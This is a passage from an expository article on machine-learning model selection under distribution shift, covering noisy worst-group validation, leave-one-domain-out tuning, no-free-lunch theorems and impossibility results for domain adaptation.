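The learning rate with the best validation score, 0.001, scored 0.009 below the best one on CVC-ColonDB. When Kutlusan and Li repeated a run with the same settings and random seed, the scores differed by up to 0.013, so this gap is within the noise. Ranked by average score over the three test sets, the four learning rates were in the same order as on validation, a rank transfer of 1. All the CVC-T images also appear in CVC-ColonDB, but leaving CVC-T out doesn't change the order. In the skin search, the corresponding shortfall averaged 0.002.

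In the same study, a much larger failure appeared when the pool mixed models trained in different ways. For breast ultrasound, the researchers trained from scratch two U-Nets, a standard design for outlining objects in medical images. They also adapted DINOv2, a model pretrained on 142 million ordinary photographs, once with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices, and once with BitFit, which changes only the network's bias terms.

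| Model | Validation | BrEaST test set | BUS-UCLM test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual U-Net | 0.824 | 0.646 | 0.598 |
| Plain U-Net | 0.818 | 0.655 | 0.632 |
| DINOv2 with LoRA | 0.803 | 0.713 | 0.705 |
| DINOv2 with BitFit | 0.785 | 0.734 | 0.745 |

These four models rank in reverse order on both test sets compared with validation. Choosing by ordinary validation would select the residual U-Net, with a selection regret of 0.087 on BrEaST and 0.147 on BUS-UCLM, several times the noise level. The reversal doesn't hold for every version of DINOv2, since one with frozen pretrained weights scored only 0.649 on validation and was also the worst on BrEaST. Differences between the validation scores are less certain than those between the test scores, because the validation set had only 54 images and the researchers also used it to decide when to stop training.

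The two adapted models had higher effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues use the term, than the U-Nets. They were more accurate on images from other hospitals than U-Nets with the same validation scores would be expected to be. A developer choosing a learning rate for one type of model could reasonably have relied on validation scores alone, but choosing between a U-Net trained from scratch and an adapted pretrained model would have required at least some images from another hospital.

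## When robust validation picks the wrong model

Robust validation, such as testing on images from another hospital, sometimes selects a model that is less accurate in distribution and no more accurate after a distribution shift. One cause is sampling error, because a worst-case score may depend on only a few dozen examples. Another is that the shift in the validation data may differ from the shift that occurs in use.

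### Sampling error in a small group

If a model's true accuracy on a group is $a$, its measured accuracy on $n$ examples from that group has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If a validation set has 5,000 examples and the minority group makes up 1% of them, accuracy on that group is measured on only 50 examples. For a model with 95% accuracy overall and 80% on the minority group, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points for overall accuracy and 5.7 for minority-group accuracy.

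Suppose the pool contains these two invented models:

| | True average accuracy | True minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model G | 95% | 83% |
| Model H | 93% | 80% |

Model G is better on both measures, so both selection rules should choose it. Ordinary validation on 5,000 examples almost always picks it. But if the developer measures each model's minority accuracy on a separate sample of 50 minority examples, Model H comes out ahead about 35% of the time. Choosing Model H loses 2 points of average accuracy and 3 points of minority accuracy. Reducing the chance of this mistake to 5% would take about 900 minority examples per model. If minority examples make up 1% of the data, that means a validation set of 90,000, unless the developer collects extra minority examples.

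Scoring both models on the same examples helps, because an unusually hard sample then lowers both scores. The standard error of the difference becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in accuracy and $d$ is the share of examples that exactly one of the models gets right. If the models made their mistakes independently, $d$ would be about 30%, and pairing would gain nothing. Models trained on the same data usually share many mistakes. If $d$ is 9%, the chance of choosing Model H falls from 35% to about 24%, and about 270 minority examples are enough to reduce it to 5%.

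Most developers already score every candidate on one validation set, so they already get the benefit of pairing. Calculating the paired standard error is still worthwhile because it shows whether a gap is large enough to act on. Here the standard error is 4.2 points, so a measured gap of 3 points is weak evidence. Pairing helps much less when the candidates have different worst groups, because their worst-group scores then come from different examples.

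A larger pool makes the problem worse. If 20 candidates all have a true minority accuracy of 80% and make independent mistakes on 50 examples, the highest score will be around 90%. That score is about 10 points too high, and the model that got it won only by chance. Robust validation then amounts to picking a model at random, and the expected loss in in-distribution accuracy is the difference between the pool's best and its average.

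The noise matters less when the candidates differ more in worst-group accuracy. On the benchmarks where worst-group tuning helped greatly, it changed that accuracy by tens of points, so an error of 5 or 6 points would seldom have reversed the choice. This may be why a validation set of only 119 images was enough for Liu and colleagues on Waterbirds.

### The lowest of many noisy scores

Measured worst-group accuracy is also too low on average, especially when there are many groups. Each group's measured accuracy is right on average, but the lowest one tends to come from a group whose validation sample was unlucky. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on every group and each group has 50 validation examples, the expected worst-group score is about 74% with 4 groups, 70% with 16 and 67% with 64.

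Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, give this drop as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ for $m$ groups whose scores have standard deviation $\sigma$. For normally distributed scores, the formula is an upper limit. With 64 groups, it gives 16 points, compared with 13 in the example.

The bias affects selection because it lowers scores more for models that do about equally well on many groups. With 16 groups of 50 examples, a model with 80% true accuracy on every group has an expected worst-group score of about 70%. A model with 72% on one group and 90% on the other fifteen has an expected score of about 72%, because its weak group usually scores lowest and the minimum stays close to that group's true accuracy. Worst-group validation will therefore choose the second model more often than not, although its true worst-group accuracy is 8 points lower.

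Mussard and colleagues propose averaging the scores of the three lowest-scoring groups instead of using only the lowest score. They tested this on images altered with style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the look of another picture, such as a storm or a Chinese painting. Each class appeared mostly in one style in the training data, so a model could use style as a misleading cue. The eight classes and eight styles made 64 groups. They trained with group subsampling, which had done well in the study by Idrissi and colleagues.

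The table gives worst-group test accuracy with 64 groups. Each figure averages 50 training runs over ten different choices of classes and styles.

| Dataset | Tuned by average over all groups | Tuned by worst group | Tuned by three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
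| Satellite images | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Tuning by average accuracy on the three worst groups gave better worst-group accuracy than tuning by the worst group alone on five of the six datasets. The gains on birds and plants are much larger than their standard errors, but most of the others could be noise. With 16 groups, the three-group average did better on only three of the six datasets, which fits the idea that the lowest group accuracy becomes less reliable as groups are added.

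Tuning by the average over all groups also beat worst-group tuning on four of the six datasets. This doesn't quite show that ordinary validation is better, because Mussard and colleagues balanced the validation sets across groups. A rare combination of class and style counted as much as a common one, so the average was already a fairly robust criterion. The tuning criterion also affected more than the final choice of model, because the procedure used earlier scores to decide which hyperparameters to try next. When the worst group scores near zero under almost every setting, as on the texture dataset, those scores provide little information to guide the search.

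Averaging accuracy over the three worst groups can hide very poor accuracy on one of them. A model with 40%, 90% and 90% on its three worst groups averages 73%, which beats a model with 70% on all three. A developer who cares about every group would want the second model.

### Tuning with 26,000 examples and with 260

*Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) compares tuning by total loss with tuning by worst-group loss at two sample sizes. It studies *multi-group learning*, which aims for a single predictor that does almost as well on each group as the best simple predictor for that group. Three of the algorithms it discusses repeatedly find a group on which some available predictor would do clearly better than the current one, and switch to that predictor for the group. They stop when no large improvement is left. The main hyperparameter is the minimum improvement that justifies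 a switch.

The simulation is designed so that total loss and worst-group loss conflict. Correcting the predictions for one group lowers the total loss but raises the loss on a smaller group that overlaps with it. Tuning by total loss therefore tends to favor settings that make this correction, while tuning by worst-group loss tends to favor those that avoid it.

With 26,000 training examples, tuning for worst-group loss gave lower worst-group loss but higher total loss than tuning for total loss. This was a poor trade-off for Sleeping Expert, an algorithm that chooses randomly among predictors, because worst-group tuning raised its total loss substantially and lowered its worst-group loss only slightly.

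With 260 training examples, worst-group tuning became unreliable. Sleeping Expert could have a higher worst-group loss when tuned by worst-group loss than when tuned by total loss. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of the worst-group score. They advise tuning by the metric that matters for the application when there is enough validation data, and by total loss otherwise.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is one simulation with 20 runs at each sample size. A smaller training sample also makes the fitted predictors less stable, so the noisy selection scores may not account for all of the difference. The simulation also doesn't show whether a developer with 2,000 examples is above or below the cutoff. The standard errors of the developer's own group scores are a better guide.

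### Validating on one shift and deploying on another

More validation data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if the validation shift differs from the shift the model will face in use. A developer with data from several domains, such as hospitals or camera locations, can hold one out and test a model on it. But the target will be another domain, and settings chosen on the held-out domain may not suit it.

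Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the benchmark DomainBed partly to compare ways of selecting models in this situation. Their held-out-domain rule is *leave-one-domain-out* validation:

1. For each hyperparameter setting, train one model per training domain, leaving that domain out.
2. Score each model on the domain it did not see, and average the scores.
3. Take the setting with the highest average and train a final model on all the training domains.

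Leave-one-domain-out validation is reasonable if the target resembles one more draw from the same source as the training domains, but three or four domains give little evidence of whether it does. In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary validation on the training domains chose better models than leave-one-domain-out validation across several datasets and algorithms. Selection using test-domain data did better still, so ordinary validation was not finding the best models in the pool. DomainBed is better known for its comparison of training methods. *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) recounts that empirical risk minimization (ERM) often matched or beat more complex methods once the comparison was rigorous.

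The *WILDS* benchmark of Koh and colleagues provides two validation sets for some of its datasets, one from the training distribution and one from a distribution that differs from both the training and test distributions. In its tissue-slide task, the training images come from three hospitals, the shifted validation images from a fourth and the test images from a fifth. ERM models averaged about 93% accuracy on new images from the training hospitals, 85% at the validation hospital and 70% at the test hospital. The shifted validation set gave a more realistic estimate of test accuracy than the in-distribution one, but it was still 15 points too high to serve as a worst case. These averages do not show which validation set ranks candidate models better.

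Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, did compare the choices that result. Their models identify attributes of an object in an image, such as its shape and color, and the test images show combinations absent from training. A model might have seen red cubes and blue spheres, for example, and then have to recognize a blue cube. The researchers used the training records of more than 3,600 models to compare rules for choosing a checkpoint:

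| Selection rule | Average shortfall from the best checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on new images of familiar combinations | 9.26 points |
| Accuracy on one combination held out of training | 9.97 points |

Selection regret is the difference between the selected model's test accuracy and the highest test accuracy at any time during the run. Validating on an unfamiliar combination produced 0.71 points more regret than ordinary validation, although it seems closer to the real task. Both methods had more than 9 points of regret, so ordinary validation also performed poorly here. A weighted mix of the two scores did not beat ordinary validation.

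A single held-out combination is also a narrow test. On a dataset of puzzle images, one standard network averaged 79% on the held-out combination and 38% on the test combinations. On a dataset of simple shapes, most networks scored 100% on familiar combinations and close to zero on both the held-out and the test combinations. When scores are this similar, neither rule has much basis for choosing between models. Holding out several combinations might have worked better, but it would have removed more variety from the training data.

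### A rule fixed before the test

A developer could respond by designing a better rule for combining scores from held-out domains. But a developer who tries many rules on the same benchmarks will eventually find one that works there by luck. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, guards against this by developing a rule on some datasets and testing it on others.

Zaveri first compared a simpler robust criterion with ordinary validation on two datasets. The criterion was half the average score over held-out domains plus half the lowest score. The domains in PACS are paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and those in the sentiment dataset are reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products. Each domain was the target in turn, and the other three were used for training and validation. Zaveri used 100 hyperparameter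 settings per search and ten repetitions, and measured performance by *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracies on the separate classes.

On PACS, the robust criterion changed target accuracy by -0.121 points compared with ordinary validation (95% interval -1.025 to +0.828). On the sentiment data, it changed target accuracy by -0.344 points (interval -0.651 to -0.045) and did worse in nine of the ten repetitions, so the loss was small but fairly consistent. The largest part of that loss came from electronics reviews, where the robust criterion lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and did not beat ordinary validation in any repetition.

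These figures come from an adaptive search that tries new settings near the best ones found so far. It found settings with higher robust scores than random search did, but the higher scores did not lead to better target accuracy. Reducing the weight on the lowest score from a half to a quarter gave a gain of 0.310 points on PACS, with an interval that includes zero, and a loss of 0.408 points on the sentiment data.

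For the second study, Zaveri used a fixed pool of 64 hyperparameter configurations for each task, so that every selection rule chose from the same candidates. The models were image classifiers built on a pretrained network with most layers frozen. Zaveri used two datasets, VLCS and Office-Home, for development, and measured the accuracy of all 64 candidates on each of their eight targets so that she could calculate rank transfer and selection regret.

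| Score used for ranking | Rank transfer, VLCS | Rank transfer, Office-Home | Average selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 points |
| Average over held-out domains | 0.67 | 0.98 | 2.06 points |
| Average minus standard deviation over held-out domains | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.16 points |

The held-out-domain scores ranked the candidates better on Office-Home and worse on VLCS. Ordinary validation had the lowest regret overall, although the candidates in the pools differed enough for a poor choice to matter. The best candidate beat the median one by 2.8 to 9.5 points, depending on the target.

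Zaveri then settled on a rule that combines the two kinds of score. It keeps the 16 configurations with the best ordinary validation scores, and from these it takes the one with the highest value of

$$\bar{A} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\big(A_e - \bar{A}\big)^2}$$

where $A_e$ is the accuracy on domain $e$ when training leaves it out, $\bar{A}$ is the average over the $m$ training domains, and a final average over three random seeds reduces the noise. Subtracting the standard deviation penalizes settings that do well on some domains and badly on others. Zaveri froze this rule before training or testing anything on two new datasets with 14 target domains between them. TerraIncognita has photographs of wild animals from cameras at four locations, and SVIRO has images of the interiors of ten car models.

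| Dataset | Targets | Change in target accuracy from ordinary validation | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 4 | +0.444 points | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | 10 | -0.251 points | 3 | 7 |
| Both, equally weighted | 14 | +0.097 points | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined change runs from -0.685 to +0.960 points. The estimate is a gain of 0.097 points if each dataset counts equally, but a loss of about 0.05 if each of the 14 targets counts equally. Individual targets changed much more than the average. The frozen rule gained 2.7 points at one camera location and lost 4.3 points on one car model.

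In all 14 cases, the rule chose a configuration with a strictly better held-out-domain score than the configuration with the best ordinary validation accuracy. It gave up any lead the latter had in ordinary validation accuracy, but target accuracy improved in only five cases.

### What the interval leaves open

The result does not show that the two criteria are equivalent. The data are compatible with both an average loss of two thirds of a point and an average gain of almost one point, and a developer might care about either. To show equivalence, Zaveri would have had to state in advance what difference was small enough to ignore, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. The five wins and nine losses don't show that the robust rule is worse, either. A fair coin would give five or fewer heads in 14 tosses about 21% of the time, and the 14 tasks are not independent, because they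 share training domains.

Random variation in training also makes the two choices harder to compare. Zaveri trained each selected configuration with five random seeds, and in 11 of the 14 tasks the robust choice beat the ordinary one under some seeds and lost under others. On TerraIncognita, the accuracy of a single configuration typically had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, several times the average effect.

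Better held-out-domain scores may have failed to carry over for several reasons, which the study can't separate. The training domains may not differ from each other in the same ways they differ from the target. The penalty for uneven scores may respond to noise. Leaving out a domain also changes the training problem. On a dataset with four domains, the validation models learn from two domains and the final model from three, so the best settings for one may not be the best for the other. Leave-one-domain-out validation in DomainBed has the same weakness. Ordinary validation avoids it because its models train on the same mixture of domains as the final model.

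Ordinary validation took 2,688 training runs across the 14 tasks, and the held-out-domain scores took another 4,896. These results all come from one pretrained network, ResNet-18, with a short training schedule of 200 updates. Larger models or longer training could change them.

The rule won five times and lost three when it chose a configuration from the top eight by ordinary validation, but it lost all six times when it chose one ranked ninth to sixteenth. This pattern, noticed after the results were in, suggested limiting the rule to the top eight. When Zaveri did this on all four datasets, target accuracy fell by 0.371 points on average, with an interval that includes zero. Seven of the nine robust variants in this later comparison had a lower average than ordinary validation, but none differed from it by more than the uncertainty.

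Zaveri also simulated a developer who picks a selection rule based on its past results. For each of four datasets, the developer used the rule that had done best on the other three, with ordinary validation always among the options. Compared with using ordinary validation every time, target accuracy rose by 0.2 points on two datasets and fell by 0.3 and 1.9 points on the others, for an average loss of 0.425 points.

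## What no-free-lunch theorems say about robust selection

No selection rule in these experiments did best on every dataset. Researchers often explain such results by citing the "no free lunch" theorems, but the theorems are narrower than the claim they are taken to support, that no method beats another without assumptions about the problem. That claim would give a developer no more reason to trust ordinary or robust validation than a coin toss. When every mistake counts equally and nothing limits how unfamiliar inputs might be labeled, the same reasoning slightly favors ordinary validation.

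### Two theorems with one name

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, revisits a result he first published in the 1990s. A learner is any rule that turns a training set into a classifier, and its *off-training-set error* is its error on inputs outside the training set. If there are finitely many inputs with binary labels and every mistake counts equally, this error is exactly 1/2 for every learner when averaged uniformly over all possible labelings of the inputs.

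The learning-theory version concerns each learner's worst case rather than an average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) quotes it from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. If the training sample has at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs, every learner has an expected error of at least 1/4 on some distribution where another learner makes no mistakes. The error is measured over all inputs, including those in the training set.

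To prove this, suppose there are $2n$ equally likely inputs and $n$ training examples, so at least half of the inputs are unseen. Averaged over all labelings, the learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its average error is at least 1/4. The learner's error must therefore be at least 1/4 on some labeling. Another learner, which always outputs that labeling, makes no mistakes on it.

Wolpert's theorem implies that all learners perform equally well on average. The learning-theory version implies only that no learner succeeds on every problem, so one learner could still beat another on most problems. It also applies only when the sample is small. *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) extends this version to distributions in which some examples are more common than others. A learner then needs on the order of the exponential of the Rényi entropy in examples, where Rényi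 entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. That exponential is a million for a distribution spread evenly over a million possible examples, and smaller if some of them are more common than the rest.

Both theorems apply to model selection, because training a pool of models in a fixed way and choosing one by a fixed rule is a way of turning data into a classifier. Neither theorem involves a distribution shift. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* that the standard theory assumes one fixed, unknown distribution produces all the data.

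### Choosing the model with the worst score

Wolpert gives the example of *anti-cross-validation*, in which a developer runs cross-validation and keeps the candidate with the *highest* error. His theorem implies that this does as well as ordinary cross-validation on average.

A case adapted from Sterkenburg and Grünwald shows why. Three yes/no features (temperature, color and smell) distinguish eight kinds of oatmeal, and the task is to predict which kinds are tasty. A developer has tasted six of them and used the results to train and validate two models. For the two untasted kinds, the model with the better validation score predicts "bad" and "tasty", and the other model predicts "tasty" for both. There are four possible truths:

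| True labels of the two untasted kinds | Error of the validation winner | Error of the validation loser |
|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 1/2 | 1 |
| bad, tasty | 0 | 1/2 |
| tasty, bad | 1 | 1/2 |
| tasty, tasty | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The validation scores depend only on the six kinds already tasted, so the same model wins validation in every row. It does better than the other model in two rows and worse in the other two. Any other predictions would also average 1/2, because each prediction is right in exactly two of the four rows. The same holds for any results on the six tasted kinds.

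Wolpert argues that the preference for cross-validation over anti-cross-validation depends on an assumption about which problems occur, and that nobody has managed to formalize this assumption. He doesn't recommend anti-cross-validation. He finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it, and he says that problems on which it wins are difficult to construct. He also notes that when two methods have equal averages, one might still win by a wide margin on some problems and never lose by that much on any. He speculates that such differences could eventually justify cross-validation.

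The theorem seems to contradict a well-known guarantee. Suppose a developer trains $N$ candidates on half of $n$ examples and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the other half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that, whatever the distribution, the chosen model's expected error exceeds the best candidate's by at most $\sqrt{\ln N/n}$. With 50 candidates and 20,000 examples, this bound is 1.4 percentage points. By the same argument, keeping the model that makes the most mistakes gives an expected error close to the worst candidate's.

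The guarantee covers all inputs and Wolpert's theorem only unseen ones, but this rarely makes much difference. With 40 yes/no features in equally likely combinations and up to a million training examples, Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that error on all inputs and error on unseen inputs differ by less than about one in a million. They reconcile the two results by noting that the theorem's uniform average amounts to assuming random labels. Nearly every model chosen in advance then has an error close to 1/2, so the best and worst candidates in the pool are almost equally bad. A 5% error on 10,000 validation examples would almost never occur under such labels.

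Wolpert objects that developers know their data but not the true labeling, so they should average over the labelings consistent with that data. That average is still 1/2. Someone completely certain that all labelings are equally likely would therefore have to treat the 5% score as a coincidence.

### Target inputs that never occur in training

Similar reasoning applies to a shift that brings in unfamiliar inputs. The derivation below rests on these assumptions:

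- Labels are binary, and every mistake counts equally.
- A share $m$ of target inputs lies outside the *support* of the training distribution, which means that such inputs never occur in training.
- The remaining $1-m$ follow the training distribution, including its labels.
- The candidates are finished models, and their predictions do not depend on the labels outside the support.

Let $R$ be a model's in-distribution error. On the familiar part of the target data, its error is still $R$. Outside the support, each input has one label in half of all possible labelings and the other label in the other half, so any prediction is wrong half the time on average. In the worst labeling for that model, every prediction outside the support is wrong. Therefore

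$$\text{average target error} = (1-m)R + \frac{m}{2}, \qquad \text{worst-case target error} = (1-m)R + m$$

The terms $m/2$ and $m$ are the same for every model, so the model with the lowest $R$ wins under both criteria. For models A and B from the opening example and $m$ = 0.3, the results are:

| | In-distribution error | Average over labelings outside the support | Worst labeling outside the support |
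|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.7% | 19.0% | 34.0% |
| Model B | 6.6% | 19.6% | 34.6% |

A's lead shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.63 because familiar inputs make up only 70% of the target, but A stays ahead for every value of $m$. Under these assumptions, there is no reason to give up in-distribution accuracy. B's strength on the minority doesn't change the ranking, because the minority is still 10% of the familiar inputs and B has no known advantage on the unfamiliar ones. Hu and colleagues' theorem gives the same ranking when a shift only reweights individual examples within the support.

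B also has the higher worst-case regret. If the two models disagree on 20% of the outside inputs, then across all labelings of those inputs A trails B by at most 0.3 × 20 − 0.63 = 5.37 points, while B can trail A by 6.63 points. But with three or more candidates, worst-case regret can favor a model whose outside predictions are a compromise between those of the others, even if its in-distribution error is slightly higher.

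The average result holds whenever each outside input is equally likely to have either label, which is a weaker condition than a uniform distribution over labelings. For example, a single fair coin toss could decide one label for all the outside inputs. Those labels would be highly regular but still unrelated to the training data.

The derivation requires every mistake to count equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that Wolpert's theorem can fail for other losses. Suppose a model gives probability $q$ to one of two labels and the loss is the squared error. Averaged over the two labels, its loss is $0.25 + (q-0.5)^2$, which is lowest at $q = 0.5$, when the model is completely uncertain. The following invented models show the effect for $m$ = 0.3.

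| | In-distribution squared error | Probability given to the predicted label outside the support | Average target loss | Worst-case target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident model | 0.04 | 95% | 0.164 | 0.299 |
| Cautious model | 0.05 | 60% | 0.113 | 0.143 |

Ordinary validation favors the confident model, but the cautious one does better on unfamiliar inputs, both on average and in the worst case, with no assumption about the labels of those inputs. A developer who expects unfamiliar inputs and cares about the quality of the predicted probabilities therefore has a reason to give up some in-distribution performance. Checking whether the cautious model is better requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs but not their labels.

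### How a smaller ambiguity set changes the choice

The worst case above comes from an ambiguity set that allows every labeling outside the support. A developer who can rule out some of those labelings may have a reason to prefer B. Suppose a new hospital uses a different scanner, so that some of its images look unlike any in the training data, but its patients belong to the same two groups. If each model's error within a group carries over to the new images, the outside inputs behave like some mixture of the known groups. With $m$ = 0.3 again, the target errors are:

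| Outside inputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All like the majority | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| Half like each group | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| All like the minority | 13.0% | 8.2% |

The last row is now the worst case for both models, and robust validation selects B. B also has the lower target error whenever more than about 24% of the outside inputs behave like the minority. If all of them do, B is better once the outside inputs make up 4.8% of the target.

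B's advantage depends entirely on the assumption that group errors carry over to the new scanner, which the training data can't confirm. If the new scanner disrupts B more than A, that advantage could disappear. The developer needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the scanners differ or a few labeled images from the new one.

An assumption about distance can have the same effect. The two classifiers from earlier both get ten training points right, but the first has points 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 from its boundary, while the second has all ten at 0.5. If every outside input lies within 0.35 of one of these points and shares its label, and each point is equally likely to be the nearby one, the first classifier could be wrong on up to 30% of the outside inputs, while the second can't be wrong on any. Ordinary validation can't distinguish them, because neither makes a mistake in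 distribution.

Developers may also know what kind of disturbance to expect. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, connects the no-free-lunch idea to disturbances that shift the data. For two balanced classes, Liu relates accuracy after the disturbance, $\tilde A$, to ordinary accuracy, $A$, and the probability $A^*$ that the disturbance leaves a prediction unchanged:

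$$\tilde A = A\,A^* + (1-A)(1-A^*)$$

The formula holds if the disturbance is as likely to flip a wrong prediction as a right one. A model with 95% accuracy that keeps 80% of its predictions has 77% accuracy after the disturbance, while a model with 92% accuracy that keeps 90% of them has 83.6%. If the disturbance flips half of a model's predictions, its accuracy afterward is 50%, whatever it was before.

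### Objections to the uniform average

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main objection to Wolpert's interpretation is that the uniform average already assumes that learning is impossible. If every labeling of the unseen inputs is equally likely, the training labels carry no information about them. All learners tie under that assumption, but this is little evidence about how they compare when learning is possible.

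Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real data are nothing like uniform samples. They use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Random labels almost never have a short program. For example, the probability that a program of 900 bits or less can produce a given set of 1,000 random binary labels is below 1 in 10^29. Real labels, however, compress well. When Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to encode the labels of image and tabular datasets, the encoding for most datasets took far less space than listing the labels directly, even after adding the size of the network.

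Goldblum and colleagues also found that the same kind of model can suit very different data. Convolutional networks, designed for photographs, did well on tables about subjects such as airline delays after the researchers turned each row into a small image. They attribute this to a shared bias toward simple patterns and conclude that no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to build models.

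Goldblum and colleagues also make a strong case for cross-validation. They calculate that if someone uses 20,000 validation examples to choose among 100 million models, the gap between validation and test error is below 3.4 percentage points with more than 99% probability. (The bound they cite gives about 2.4.) But this requires test data from the same distribution as the validation data, and they distinguish hard learning problems from shifts in the test data.

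The compressibility of real data is a good reason to reject the uniform average, but a preference for simple patterns may not help a developer choose the rule that will keep working after a shift. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and no other animal does, "has the shape of a cow" and "stands on grass" both fit the labels perfectly. Both rules might be fairly simple, and the second could even be simpler, but they give different answers for a cow on a beach.

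In optimization, where the task is to search for the input with the best value, ties between methods break easily. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, start from a known theorem that all search methods tie over a set of equally likely problems only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling which input has which value always gives another problem in the set. For four inputs and two possible values, only 31 of the 65,535 nonempty sets of problems qualify. Limiting how sharply values change between neighboring inputs is enough to break the condition. Igel and Toussaint warn that breaking it makes an advantage possible but does not show which method has one.

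Wolpert replies to his critics that he never proposed the uniform distribution as a description of the world and uses it as a tool for comparing methods. Showing that the real distribution of problems isn't uniform does not show that it favors cross-validation. In the search version of the theorem, methods also perform equally well in a uniform average over all possible *distributions* of problems. Wolpert considers a preference for short programs consistent with his theorem because he sees it as another assumption about which problems occur.

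Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has no better justification for weighting all problems equally. They doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to all possible learning problems. Instead, they justify a method relative to what its user supplies. Cross-validation takes a set of candidates and, if the data come from one distribution, does almost as well as the best of them. Anti-cross-validation has no comparable guarantee. The developer still has to judge from knowledge of the problem whether the candidates are any good.

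This seems the most useful standard for model selection, and it extends to robust validation, where the developer supplies an ambiguity set as well as a pool of candidate models. If the set contains the target distribution and the scores are accurate, the chosen model's target error is no higher than its worst-case score, and no other candidate has a lower worst-case score. Ordinary validation instead assumes that the target distribution matches the validation data, or at least that the models rank in the same order on both. The developer must decide which assumption is more believable in each case, and there may be no general answer.

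### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

Some limits don't depend on how anyone weights the possible problems. In *domain adaptation*, a developer has labeled training data from one distribution and wants a classifier for another, often with the help of unlabeled target examples. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study three assumptions that might make this possible:

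- The training and target inputs have similar distributions.
- Some classifier in the model class has low error on both distributions.
- The shift is a covariate shift.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" (Ben-David et al., 2010) considers three assumptions: the training and target inputs have similar distributions, some classifier in the hypothesis class has low error on both, and the probability of each label given an input is the same in both (covariate shift). The paper proves that no method without labeled target data is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

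Suppose that the training and target inputs do not overlap, and that two available classifiers both fit the training data perfectly but give opposite answers on every target input. Either classifier could be the correct one on the target. Both cases satisfy covariate shift, and in each the correct classifier makes no mistakes on either distribution. The developer sees the same labeled training data and unlabeled target data in both cases, so any classifier they choose will be wrong on at least half of the target inputs in at least one case.

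Similar-looking inputs alone don't solve this. Suppose the training inputs are the even numbers from 1 to 1,000, the target inputs are the odd ones, and the model class contains rules that split the numbers at some threshold. No threshold separates the two sets, since the shares of even and odd numbers below any threshold differ by at most 1 in 500. Even numbers above 500 have label 1, and the rest have label 0. The odd numbers might follow the same rule or its exact reverse. Both cases satisfy covariate shift because no number belongs to both sets, and the developer can't tell them apart without target labels. In the reversed case, no threshold rule has low error on both sets.

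Nobody would seriously expect odd numbers to follow the reverse rule, but ruling that out requires an assumption about how labels relate across the two distributions. The developer must supply this assumption. Robust validation on the even numbers can't test it, however the developer weights them.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010) asks when a classifier trained on one distribution will do well on another, the target distribution. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a bound from this line of work that shows how limiting the shift between the distributions limits the target error. Apart from sampling error, a classifier's target error is at most its error on the training distribution plus two penalties. The first is the average difference between the two labeling rules on training inputs. The second is the *total variation distance*, the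 largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs.

In the derivation with unfamiliar inputs, the labeling rules agree on the training inputs and the total variation distance is $m$. For $m$ = 0.3, the bound is 35.7% for model A and 36.6% for B, slightly above the exact worst cases of 34.0% and 34.6%. The bound adds the same penalty for both models, so it also gives no reason to prefer B. A bound can favor the model with higher in-distribution error only if its penalty depends on the model, as it did under the restriction to known groups.

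Even under strong assumptions, learning may require a great deal of data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, assume a very close relation between the two distributions and a small model class that contains a perfect classifier for the target. The total number of examples required still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of these can be unlabeled target examples, and the number of labeled ones needed is then the usual amount for ordinary learning. Unlabeled target data are often cheap, so this helps a developer who can collect them before choosing a model.

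### Choosing a model class without knowing how well it transfers

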